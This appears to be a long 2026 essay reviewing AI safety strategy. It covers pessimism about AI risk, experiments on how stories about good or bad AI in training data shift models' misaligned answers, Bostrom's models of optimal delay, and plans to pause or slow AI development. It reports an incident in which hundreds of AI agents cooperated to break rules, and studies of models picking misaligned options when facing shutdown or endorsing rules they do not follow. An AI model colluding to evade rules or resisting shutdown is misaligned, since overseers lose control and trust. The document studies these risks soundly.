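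The plan in 2024, as the author understood it, had three steps. Companies would promise to stop if their models became too dangerous, which would provide more time. Researchers would then develop AI that could double or triple their productivity, with safety methods that only had to work on systems of that strength. Finally, people would use these systems to solve the remaining technical and political problems. The community put the least effort into the last step, which many people hoped to improvise. The plan also assumed that nobody could halt AI development in the near future, so it was already somewhat defeatist about restraint.

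The second part of *Have we already lost?* says that much of this had gone wrong by early 2026. Most companies had made weaker promises than Anthropic, and Anthropic had loosened its own. AI had advanced so quickly that the author could not rule out almost complete automation of coding by 2028. The more ambitious attempts to understand models' inner workings had not produced major results. The US government openly opposed AI safety. The author also estimated that Anthropic employed most of the field's talent, which left the field exposed to the company's mistakes.

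Readers thought some of this was exaggerated. One pointed out that there are many AI safety organisations besides Anthropic, and another said the plan belonged to one part of the field. A third objected to the definition of losing, because governments or companies might prevent a catastrophe even if the AI safety community could not. OpenAI's training pauses later that year gave this objection some support.

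The third part of *Have we already lost?* gives several reasons for hope. Almost nobody building AI wants to die. Americans are suspicious of AI and would probably support slowing it, although they worry more about jobs and electricity than about extinction. Government testing institutes and most company safety teams have survived. Improvised safety methods have kept working on stronger models than some people expected. When the piece was written, models had not yet tried to sabotage their developers or pursued coherent goals of their own.

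The Hugging Face break-in a few months later weakened the last point, since hundreds of agents cooperated to break the rules. But the author had also predicted that people would respond more reasonably to concrete dangers than to abstract arguments, and Amodei's and OpenAI's responses to the break-in partly support this. Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that fear does not suddenly make people reasonable, and OpenAI's return to training within weeks is some evidence for his view.

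The author also hoped that European governments might act more independently now that they were on worse terms with the United States. A reader doubted that they could do much to slow an American AI company, but noted that the Netherlands could limit the growth of computing power by refusing to supply chipmaking equipment.

### Why people wrote off slowing down

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, noticed a double standard among people who feared extinction from AI. They were willing to spend years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but they thought it naive to try to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. Her first guess was that slowing AI was "probably" right, but she mainly wanted people to think about it before ruling it out.

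Some of the reasons she had heard were strategic. A careless rival might win the race, convincing enough people seemed impossible, and campaigning might offend friends at AI companies whose goodwill was useful. Others were personal. Some people hoped advanced AI would arrive in time to save their own lives, disliked appearing to oppose technology, or found the research too interesting to give up. These personal motives may help explain why people accepted the strategic reasons so readily, though they don't make those reasons wrong.

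Grace also suspected that people tend to treat every force as either zero or unlimited. They would count a temporary delay as no delay, and call a law useless if it could not stop every dangerous project. But a law that stopped nine dangerous projects out of ten might cut the risk considerably.

Her main evidence is that people often hold back valuable technologies. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. Progress can also be slow when nobody is trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

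These cases show that people do not always develop valuable technologies as fast as they can. They are weaker evidence about AI, because few of these technologies offered such large commercial and military rewards. Amodei expects AI to earn trillions of dollars a year and says that this much money has made even modest restrictions hard to adopt. The vaccine ban also shows that restraint can be a serious mistake.

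### Whether pessimism makes itself true

Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". One way it could fulfil itself is that people who expect to fail may stop trying, just as countries may start a race because they expect one. Amodei emphasises the political effects, arguing that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people attracted the most attention, talked about AI in an almost religious way, and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence. This provoked a backlash, and by 2025 politicians were paying more attention to AI's opportunities than to its risks.

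Amodei's own remedies are more limited. He wants simple rules now, such as requirements for companies to disclose risks, and stronger ones if clearer evidence of danger appears. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought these remedies more worth reading than the warnings.

He gives no estimate of how much the alarm contributed to the backlash. The money at stake and a change of government in Washington would have pushed politics the same way. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi accuses Amodei of false balance for presenting himself as the sensible middle while criticising people who speak plainly. thezvi thinks this narrows the range of actions people will consider.

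In another online essay from 2026, the author argues that defeatist language makes people feel powerless, so they put less pressure on governments and get less oversight of AI. The author was responding to a reader who had compared people facing AI to Native Americans facing European settlers. The author replied that Native Americans had no say in whether the settlers came, whereas people are building AI themselves and can still change its direction.

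The difference is real, but the reader made the comparison to urge people to look for dangers and engineer around them, which is not defeatism. Gloomy warnings might also make audiences give up, or frighten them into demanding action, and the author offers no evidence about which is more common. Answering that would require studies of people.

### Experiments on gloomy training text

Pessimism might also affect AI systems directly. Language models learn from text that includes stories in which AI turns against people. Amodei worries that a model could learn from these stories how an AI is supposed to behave. Researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment" and can test it by changing a model's training data.

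In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small language model, with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

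The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions about situations such as an AI facing shutdown. Each question had two answers, one aligned and one misaligned. The artificial documents had described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether the effect spread to new situations.

| What the model read | Misaligned answers, situations in the documents | Misaligned answers, new situations |
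|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Extra stories about bad AI raised the share of misaligned answers by six percentage points in familiar situations and not at all in new ones. A model that answered at random would give misaligned answers half the time, so even the worst result doesn't show a preference for misbehaving. The filtered model did better than the ordinary one, but the filter removed neutral and cheerful writing about AI as well as gloomy writing. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference was due to pessimism.

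Stories about good AI had a much larger effect. Many describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so the model still learned about the danger. This is a reason for developers to add better examples, not for people to stop writing about what could go wrong.

Tice and colleagues next trained all four models to act as assistants. When the researchers instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on stories about good AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI throughout now did better than the ordinary one. It may have learned to recognize bad behavior, which would have made that behavior easier to train away. But stories about bad AI caused a lasting increase in misaligned answers when the researchers added them late in the main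 training.

Multiple-choice answers are a weak guide to what a capable agent would do with access to real computers. The researchers could afford to train each version only once, and they did not use the reinforcement learning that leading companies now rely on.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to expect the effect of documents to be fragile. The researchers taught a much larger model about an invented world in which it had to choose ships for trading voyages. It read 190 million tokens, or short pieces of text, about dispatchers who followed a charter of rules even when this cost more. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the most profitable choice also followed the charter.

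When the two aims later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That fell to 13% when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model still described and endorsed the charter when asked about it. A model that gives the answers of a well-behaved AI might therefore act quite differently, which is another reason for caution about the multiple-choice results.

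Documents also taught rules less reliably than examples did. In another test, the later examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Documents about the other two raised the model's compliance with them from 19% to 53%. In a test with a different model, the documents increased compliance with the charter by 34 percentage points after ordinary training on examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning.

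These were invented rules about ships, so the results may not carry over to ideas about AI that appear throughout a model's training text. If they do, a little contrary training could erase the influence of good stories as well as gloomy ones. The two experiments suggest that developers' later choices matter more than how pessimistic the public debate is.

### When hope becomes a mistake

Pessimists reply that refusing to be defeatist can turn into wishful thinking. Yudkowsky describes people who meet an unwelcome fact and say that if it is true they are doomed anyway, so they may as well assume it is false. They might get away with one such assumption, but they tend to make more. If someone's plans depend on five independent assumptions, each with a 40% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 1%.

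This differs from the earlier calculation, which gave the hopeful case a 20% chance and still counted the other 80%. The difference matters most when a plan could do harm. A company might justify rushing ahead by arguing that everyone is doomed unless its alignment method works. If the method probably won't work, rushing makes things worse in the more likely case, where it fails.

A comment quoted in *On the Adolescence of Technology* makes fun of Amodei for relying on humanity to pull through at the last minute, like Inspector Clouseau or Buffy the Vampire Slayer. Amodei does write that people tend to find strength when things look darkest, but he also proposes specific measures, so the joke is a little unfair. Still, past escapes are poor evidence about a danger nobody has faced before.

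False hope can also draw effort away from stopping AI. Governments have less reason to halt development if they believe companies will solve alignment, and the companies have an interest in encouraging that belief. The 2024 plan sent many talented people to Anthropic partly because its supporters thought a halt was unachievable. Those people might have failed if they had campaigned for a halt, but few of them tried because of this assumption.

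People who want to slow AI down weaken the case for a temporary pause if they give up on alignment. Someone certain that researchers will make no progress has little reason to want a two-year pause and would have to argue for an indefinite halt.

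## How much delay is worth its cost

A pause in AI development has a downside even if everyone obeys it. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. The risks of war, engineered pandemics and other disasters also continue. These deaths and risks add up for as long as the delay lasts, so another year of delay is worthwhile only if it improves safety enough to outweigh them.

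### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long a delay should last. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the comparison other writers have used. A person who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, but everyone alive today will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

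He counts only the interests of people already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Under an impersonal view, the interests of everyone who might live in the future would also count, but he leaves that analysis for later work.

In his first model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year in rich countries, and at that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If superintelligence fails, everyone dies at once. When x is the chance of failure, launching it raises life expectancy if:

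(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The highest acceptable risk comes out so high because 1,400 years is a very long life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Readers of the paper pointed out that the very rich might keep the new medicine for themselves. If 1% of people got 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, the average would be 53.6 years and the limit would fall to about 25%. The model also leaves out anything worse than death, such as permanent rule by a tyrant with obedient AI.

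### Waiting for safety to improve

In Bostrom's second model, people can delay the launch while safety research lowers the risk, but some of them die each year while they wait. He sets the yearly death rate at 1/40, or 2.5%, and assumes that the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year. For example, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is 18% after one year and 16.2% after two.

If the launch happens after t years, a person can expect to live for:

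E(t) = (1 − e^(−mt)) / m + e^(−mt) × (1 − P(t)) × 1,400

Here m is the death rate before the launch and P(t) is the risk of catastrophe at time t. The first part counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it succeeds and the years that success would bring. E(t) is highest when the risk has fallen to:

P* = (m − 1/1,400) / (m + λ)

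If the risk of catastrophe falls by 10% a year, the rate of safety progress, λ, is about 0.105. Further delay is no longer worthwhile once the risk reaches P*, which is then about 19%. The best delay is therefore eight months if the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%.

Faster safety progress can lengthen or shorten the best delay. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because too many people would die waiting for a small improvement. The best delay is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but only 1.7 years if it falls by 90% a year, because most of the danger would soon be gone.

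Bostrom then adds three complications, each on top of the last. Discounting the future by 3% a year makes people more patient, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries of life that a launch might bring. Making life after the launch twice as good makes them less patient. Finally, people may value an extra year less if they already expect to live for centuries, which makes them more cautious again. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them.

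| | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| With life also twice as good afterwards | No delay | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| With extra years also worth less to the long-lived | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

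The best delay also depends on a person's age. In the basic model, if the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to want an early launch, so a policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would usually shorten the delay.

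### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

A year of safety research may be worth more at some times than at others. Until AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess what AGI will be like. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of safety progress just after AGI becomes available, followed by slower progress as the easier problems run out.

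In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the two fast stages do. That roughly halves the risk, from 20% to 10% or from 50% to 26%.

Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers would move quickly to AGI and then pause before fully deploying it. In 2022, Grace listed an earlier version of the idea among the arguments she had heard against slowing down. A reader of Bostrom's paper called Bostrom's strategy the "Tokyo Drift strategy", in which a driver speeds towards a cliff and pulls the handbrake at the last second.

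The advice to be swift can mean giving up a lot of safety. Suppose AGI is ten years away, the risk of catastrophe would be 50% if it were ready today, and safety research lowers that risk by 5% a year until it is ready. In Bostrom's model, someone who could make AGI ready today should do so, pause for 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of 26%. Waiting the ten years and then pausing for the same time would reduce the risk to about 16%, but too many people would die in the meantime.

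The best length for the pause depends on the death rate during it. If the starting risk is 80% in the scenario with the 1.3-year burst, the best pause is 6.3 years. If the death rate doubles once AGI is ready, perhaps because terrorists use AI to make new weapons, the best pause falls to 2.6 years. If medicine developed without superintelligence cuts the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause rises to 18 years. One reader complained that Bostrom shows how much such medicine would matter but never estimates how likely it is.

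Tests can also change the best time to launch. In Bostrom's model, people who can test the system as they go launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average delay from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In a similar scenario with faster safety progress later on, testing shortens the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

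Even a pause of 1.3 years is longer than most leads in the AI race, so a developer would probably need its rivals to pause too. Bostrom warns that real pauses could backfire. If one comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. He does not claim that his models support any particular policy.

### Objections to counting only the living

Many critics object to leaving out future people. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to stake humanity's survival on any slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complete view of ethics. He thinks it is worth knowing what follows from each part.

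He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. For example, they spend much more on services for people today than on storing nuclear waste safely, and they leave large debts to the next generation. A reader who agreed with him cited a survey in which people who were asked plainly about human extinction did not find it uniquely bad.

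But even a little concern for future people makes the best delay much longer. Another reader recalculated the case where a 20% risk falls by 10% a year, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. They would still expect to live for about 1,000 years, but the best delay would rise from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%.

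Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom ignores what living people want. He thinks that if ordinary people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most would find the question absurd, and few would answer 20% or even 1%. He offers no survey to support this. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, similarly argues that if Bostrom's model described people's interests correctly, they should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and they clearly are not.

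Haggstrom also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom had told an earlier critic that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a failed launch, unlike a failed operation, would also kill everyone who had refused.

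In a footnote to his paper, Bostrom says that the risk figure can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. One reader concluded that, by the standard of the first model, it would be worth killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since the average remaining life across everyone, including those killed, would rise from 40 years to 42. The reader considered this horrible, but still better than a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

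Bostrom replied that the first model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. The later models include other factors, such as how much people value very long lives. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. That may well be right, but the first calculation does not include this difference. A rise in average life expectancy is therefore not enough to justify a launch.

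In the basic model, people who recalculate each year how long to wait do not postpone the launch forever. They may still have 40 years left to live on average each time, but safety research has continued in the meantime and lowered the risk, so the remaining wait is shorter. People who start with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year should wait 9.4 years. A year later the risk is 45%, and they should wait another 8.4. They launch when the risk reaches about 19%, however often they repeat the calculation.

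Real people may be less consistent. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding "not today". Decision-makers who are neither old nor ill might also prefer to wait a few decades, and their successors might feel the same.

### When another year of delay is worth it

A simpler rule helps to explain these results. If people wait one more year, a share m of them die before the launch, and they lose the long lives that a successful launch would have given them. The others benefit because the risk falls by d percentage points. Leaving out small terms, waiting is worthwhile as long as:

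d > m × (1 − P)

P is the current AI risk, and it matters because people who die before the launch lose nothing if the launch would have failed anyway. Since 1 − P is never more than 1, waiting is always worthwhile if the AI risk falls faster than the background risk builds up. If a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, it drops by two percentage points in the first year. At Bostrom's death rate, waiting that year loses 2.5% × 0.8, also two points. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so the best delay is only eight months.

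Carlsmith uses a much lower death rate than Bostrom's 2.5% a year. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives nearly the same rate. Bostrom gets 2.5% by dividing one by the 40 years people have left on average, which would be right if a child and a 90-year-old were equally likely to die this year. But most people who die are old, so fewer die early in a delay and more die later as today's population ages. Carlsmith's figure is better for a delay of a few years, but too low for one of several decades.

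This correction can reverse the advice to move quickly to AGI. In the example where AGI is ten years away, Bostrom's death rate gives a person a 72% chance of living to see a successful launch if developers rush and a 64% chance if they take the ten years. With Carlsmith's rate, the chances are 73% and about 77%. These figures leave out discounting, which would favour rushing because it makes people less willing to wait for a better life.

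Some critics suggest that people who die during a long delay could have their bodies frozen, in the hope that a later superintelligence can revive them. Carlsmith replies that even a 50% chance of revival would only halve the background risk, and he thinks the real chance is much lower.

### Counting future generations

From an impersonal view, a person's death before the launch is still a tragedy, but humanity goes on. So the background risk that matters most is the chance that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, permanently ruins humanity's future. Carlsmith puts this risk at 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century.

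The table shows how much this changes the best delay, using the basic model's formula and a starting risk of 20%. The last row also assumes that a safe superintelligence would end all other existential risks.

| Yearly background risk | AI risk falls 1% a year | AI risk falls 10% a year | AI risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom, deaths of living people) | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
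| 0.75% (Carlsmith, deaths of living people) | No delay | 11 years | 4.4 years |
| 0.1% (Carlsmith, loss of humanity's future) | 79 years | 29 years | 7.1 years |

The first column shows the sharpest disagreement. A 20% risk that falls by 1% a year drops by only 0.2 percentage points in the first year. That is too little to offset the deaths of living people, but about twice what is needed to offset the background risk to humanity as a whole. The same facts can therefore justify launching immediately or waiting 79 years, depending on whose interests count.

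The longest delays in the table are not realistic, because neither safety progress nor the background risk would stay constant for decades. Carlsmith, who gives a lot of weight to future generations, thinks a delay of at least a few years, and possibly many more, would be worthwhile in a world that could start and stop a pause sensibly. The model also supports his warning against waiting for near-certainty. In the case that gives a delay of 29 years, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%. Waiting for it to fall to 0.1% would add more risk from other causes than it would remove from AI.

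Bostrom himself made the classic argument for putting safety ahead of speed in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), where he argued that even very long delays to technology can be best from an impersonal view if they lower existential risk. Suppose humanity's future could last a billion years. A ten-year delay would use up a hundred-millionth of it, so cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would make up for the lost time. The bigger drawback of the delay is a 1% chance that some other catastrophe happens during those ten years.

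Taken literally, this reasoning also produces strange results. In 2013, Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Haggstrom wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians using that estimate as a guide. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a defender of the person-affecting view objected that such numbers make the billions of people alive now count for almost nothing. But a person can care about future generations without accepting such numbers. Giving up a tenth of one's life expectancy, as in the earlier example, is a much smaller commitment.

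Concern for the future is not always a reason to delay superintelligence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with other existential risks, and tends to raise it otherwise. But the effect also depends on whether waiting reduces the AI risk. If that risk is 50% with or without a delay, delaying only adds other dangers.

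Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question the common view that people who care about the long term should want slower technological progress. Some dangers last as long as humanity has powerful weapons but lacks good defences against them. If such a period carries a 0.5% risk each year, getting through it in 20 years instead of 40 cuts the total risk from about 18% to about 10%. But superintelligence also brings a one-off risk at launch, which hurrying could increase, so speed helps only if it reduces the accumulated yearly risk by more than it raises the launch risk.

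### How fast the risk would fall

The speed of safety progress greatly affects the length of the delay in every version of the model. If the risk fell by half each year, the delays in the table above would range from 2.6 to 7.1 years, so people with very different moral views could agree on a pause of a few years. They would disagree sharply about how long to wait if the risk fell by only 1% a year.

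Bostrom tries rates from zero to 99% a year to cover the range of possibilities, and does not claim to know which is right. In the table, the 64% a year that Gan chose for his model of a joint pause would give delays of about two to five years. Carlsmith thinks it would be quite easy to cut the risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage points a year, at least for the first few years. This is plausible, since researchers would start with the easiest problems, but it is only his judgement.

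Nobody can directly observe the risk of catastrophe falling from 20% to 18%. If testers missed half as many of the secret aims planted in models as they had a year earlier, that would not show the risk from superintelligence had halved too. Progress during normal development is also an uncertain guide to progress during a pause, when a company might move far more of its researchers to safety work.

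Small differences in how much a delay reduces risk can decide whether it is worthwhile. If the risk is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile on both of Carlsmith's figures if it cuts the risk to 18%, but on neither if it cuts the risk only to 19.95%. Today's safety tests are far too imprecise to tell these two cases apart.

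## Choosing whether to race, pause or prepare to pause

Nobody can yet measure how much a year of delay would reduce the risk from AI, but companies and governments still have to choose a policy. One way to choose is to work out how likely it must be that alignment is hard for a pause to do more good than harm. The following example uses invented numbers, so its results don't apply to real decisions, though its reasoning may.

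### An illustrative decision

Let q be the chance that alignment is hard. Suppose that if it is hard, humanity has a 10% chance of surviving without a delay and a 60% chance with one. If it is easy, the chance is 95% either way. These figures exclude other dangers that continue during a delay, which lower the chance of survival by five percentage points in both cases. Suppose also that a warning sign, such as an AI system sabotaging its developers' safety tests, appears in 70% of hard cases and 20% of easy ones.

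A government could go ahead regardless, pause at once, or prepare for a pause and use it only if the warning sign appears. Suppose it prepares. If alignment is hard, the chance of survival is 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 10%, or 41.5%. If alignment is easy, one case in five brings a false alarm and an unnecessary pause, so the chance is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 95%, or 94%. The overall chances of survival are:

Go ahead: 0.95 − 0.85q

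Prepare, and pause on a warning: 0.94 − 0.525q

Pause at once: 0.90 − 0.35q

Going ahead is best if q is below about 3%, preparing to pause is best from 3% to 23%, and pausing at once is best above 23%.

These limits follow from a simpler rule, that a pause is worthwhile once the chance that alignment is hard passes 10%. A pause adds 50 points if alignment is hard but subtracts five points either way. An estimate of 3% would rise to 10% if the warning sign appeared, and an estimate of 23% would fall to 10% if it didn't. For anyone whose estimate is in between, whether the sign appears determines whether a pause is worthwhile, so it makes sense to wait for it.

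The ability to pause is valuable even to a government that will probably never use it. If q is 20%, preparing to pause raises the chance of survival from 78% to 83.5%, even though the warning sign appears only 30% of the time.

### When the brakes may fail

If an attempted pause works only half the time, perhaps because some companies evade it, and a failed attempt still lowers the chance of survival by five percentage points, the limits rise to about 7% and 40%. The table shows the chance of survival under each policy.

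| Chance that alignment is hard | Go ahead | Prepare, reliable brakes | Pause at once, reliable brakes | Prepare, brakes that work half the time | Pause at once, brakes that work half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| 20% | 78.0% | 83.5% | 83.0% | 80.0% | 78.0% |
| 30% | 69.5% | 78.3% | 79.5% | 73.0% | 72.0% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 67.8% | 72.5% | 59.0% | 60.0% |

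The less reliable the brakes, the more evidence it takes to justify using them. Someone who began 2026 with a q of 5%, and who treated the Hugging Face break-in as a warning of this kind, would now put q at about 16%. That would justify a pause if the brakes were reliable, since the threshold is then 10%, but not if they worked half the time, when the threshold is 20%.

Unreliable brakes are a poor reason to give up on pausing. If alignment were certain to be hard, a pause would be worth attempting as long as it had more than a 10% chance of working. Better brakes can also matter more than the timing of a pause. At a q of 50%, making the brakes fully reliable adds 12.5 percentage points to the chance of survival if the government pauses at once. With unreliable brakes, choosing between preparing to pause and pausing at once changes that chance by only one point.

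The example assumes that the brakes stay the same while people wait. If a pause would work half the time today but preparation could make it fully reliable before the warning arrived, preparing would be better than pausing now, whatever the value of q. If a pause would work today but only half the time later, preparing would be best only if q were between about 7% and 11%. People who agree about how hard alignment is can therefore disagree about whether to pause now because some expect the brakes to improve and others expect them to get worse.

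The example also leaves out rivals. If a pause failed because a rival kept going, the rival might finish first and be less careful. Suppose that a failed pause therefore lost ten points instead of five. With brakes that work half the time, attempting a pause would then make sense only to someone who put the chance that alignment is hard above 30%. As in the stag hunt, the best choice depends on what the rival is likely to do, which is why several of the actual plans start with China and the United States.

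### Building an off switch

MIRI's governance researchers want people to build the means to slow or stop AI development before they agree on when to use them. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four ways countries could respond to advanced AI.

In Off Switch and Halt, which they prefer, countries first build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere, then halt the most advanced work until researchers know how to continue safely. In a US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies in charge and little government intervention. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries hold each other back by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead.

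| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they describe what each arrangement would be like if countries managed to set it up. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of a halt separately, as a drawback, so the row with the lowest risks isn't necessarily the best choice. If a campaign for a halt had a 10% chance of success and otherwise left the world in Light-Touch, there would be a 90% chance of facing Light-Touch's risks.

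In May 2025, Barnett and Scher accepted that there was too little political will for a halt. They mainly asked governments to preserve the option, which resembles preparing in the example. They argue that people who doubt that AI will become misaligned should still want an off switch, because it could also help stop terrorists from using AI. This is a reasonable argument for the emergency parts of an off switch, such as the ability to shut down a dangerous system. It is a weaker argument for a halt that could last decades, which someone worried only about terrorists may not need.

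Barnett and Scher acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse an off switch and suggest that several countries enforce the rules together. They largely leave open how AI development would restart. One possibility is a single international project like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

The sabotage plan needs AI projects to have an awkward level of computer security, tight enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models but loose enough for rival governments to monitor and disable the projects. Barnett and Scher, like Carlsmith, think this standoff might not last. To keep monitoring each other's projects, countries might eventually need to cooperate so much that they would have built something close to an off switch anyway.

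### Plans that depend on political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) of Redwood Research starts from how much governments and companies are willing to do, and asks how best to use the time this allows. The last column of the table is an added illustration, not his estimate. It assumes that the risk of catastrophe starts at 40% and halves with each year of safety work.

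| | What people are willing to do | Time gained for safety work | Risk left in the illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Countries cooperate closely | About ten years | Below 0.1% |
| Plan B | The US government secures a lead and spends it on safety | One to three years | 20% to 5% |
| Plan C | The leading company spends its lead on safety | Two to nine months | 36% to 24% |
| Plan D | A small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power | Very little | Close to 40% |

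The figure for Plan A isn't credible, because progress would slow once researchers had solved the easier problems. But the figures for the first few years show why Greenblatt's plans call for different work. Researchers with ten years could study alignment thoroughly and let AI become more capable gradually, while a company with a few months would have to quickly hand much of the safety research to AI, using methods Greenblatt calls "janky".

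The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes one version of Plan A in detail. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The scenario is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction.

The two countries agree to a slowdown that each can verify the other is following. They ban runaway acceleration by AI that improves itself, but companies in several countries keep making AI more capable. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that the companies publish everything except their models' weights so that outside groups can check their work. People use the decade to solve alignment and spread control of the technology.

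Society would still have to cope with enormous changes during those ten years of slowdown. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers". According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, economic growth roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. A slowdown long enough for alignment research could therefore be too short for pensions, schools and elections to adapt.

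Like other agreements based on chips, the plan is vulnerable to better algorithms. Its rules steer companies towards using more computing power rather than developing better algorithms, but researchers would still publish their ideas. Some readers fear that one of those ideas could make AI superhuman on modest hardware.

Other readers would go further and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, so that a halt could last much longer. One reply is that this would make cheating more rewarding, because a secret project with 100,000 chips gains little if everyone else is advancing with far more, but could overtake a world that had given up its chips. Defenders of the plan also expect any treaty to break down eventually, in which case a total halt might only postpone the race. A postponed race could still be safer if researchers had used the time to solve alignment.

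Semafor reports that people who want faster AI development attacked the plan because they reject the claim that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. But a slowdown can be worthwhile even if catastrophe is far from certain. In the example above, pausing at once is best with only a one-in-four chance that alignment is hard. A stronger objection is that the plan would require two rival governments to open their most valuable projects to each other for ten years.

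### Pacing the frontier

In his 2026 proposals, Amodei assumes that developers can make AI safe without stopping, provided they slow down enough for safety work to keep up. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, takes its phrase from an employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which it links to. Amodei asks companies to let in independent evaluators first. Companies in democracies would then agree on standards and limits, and finally governments would seek agreement with authoritarian countries.

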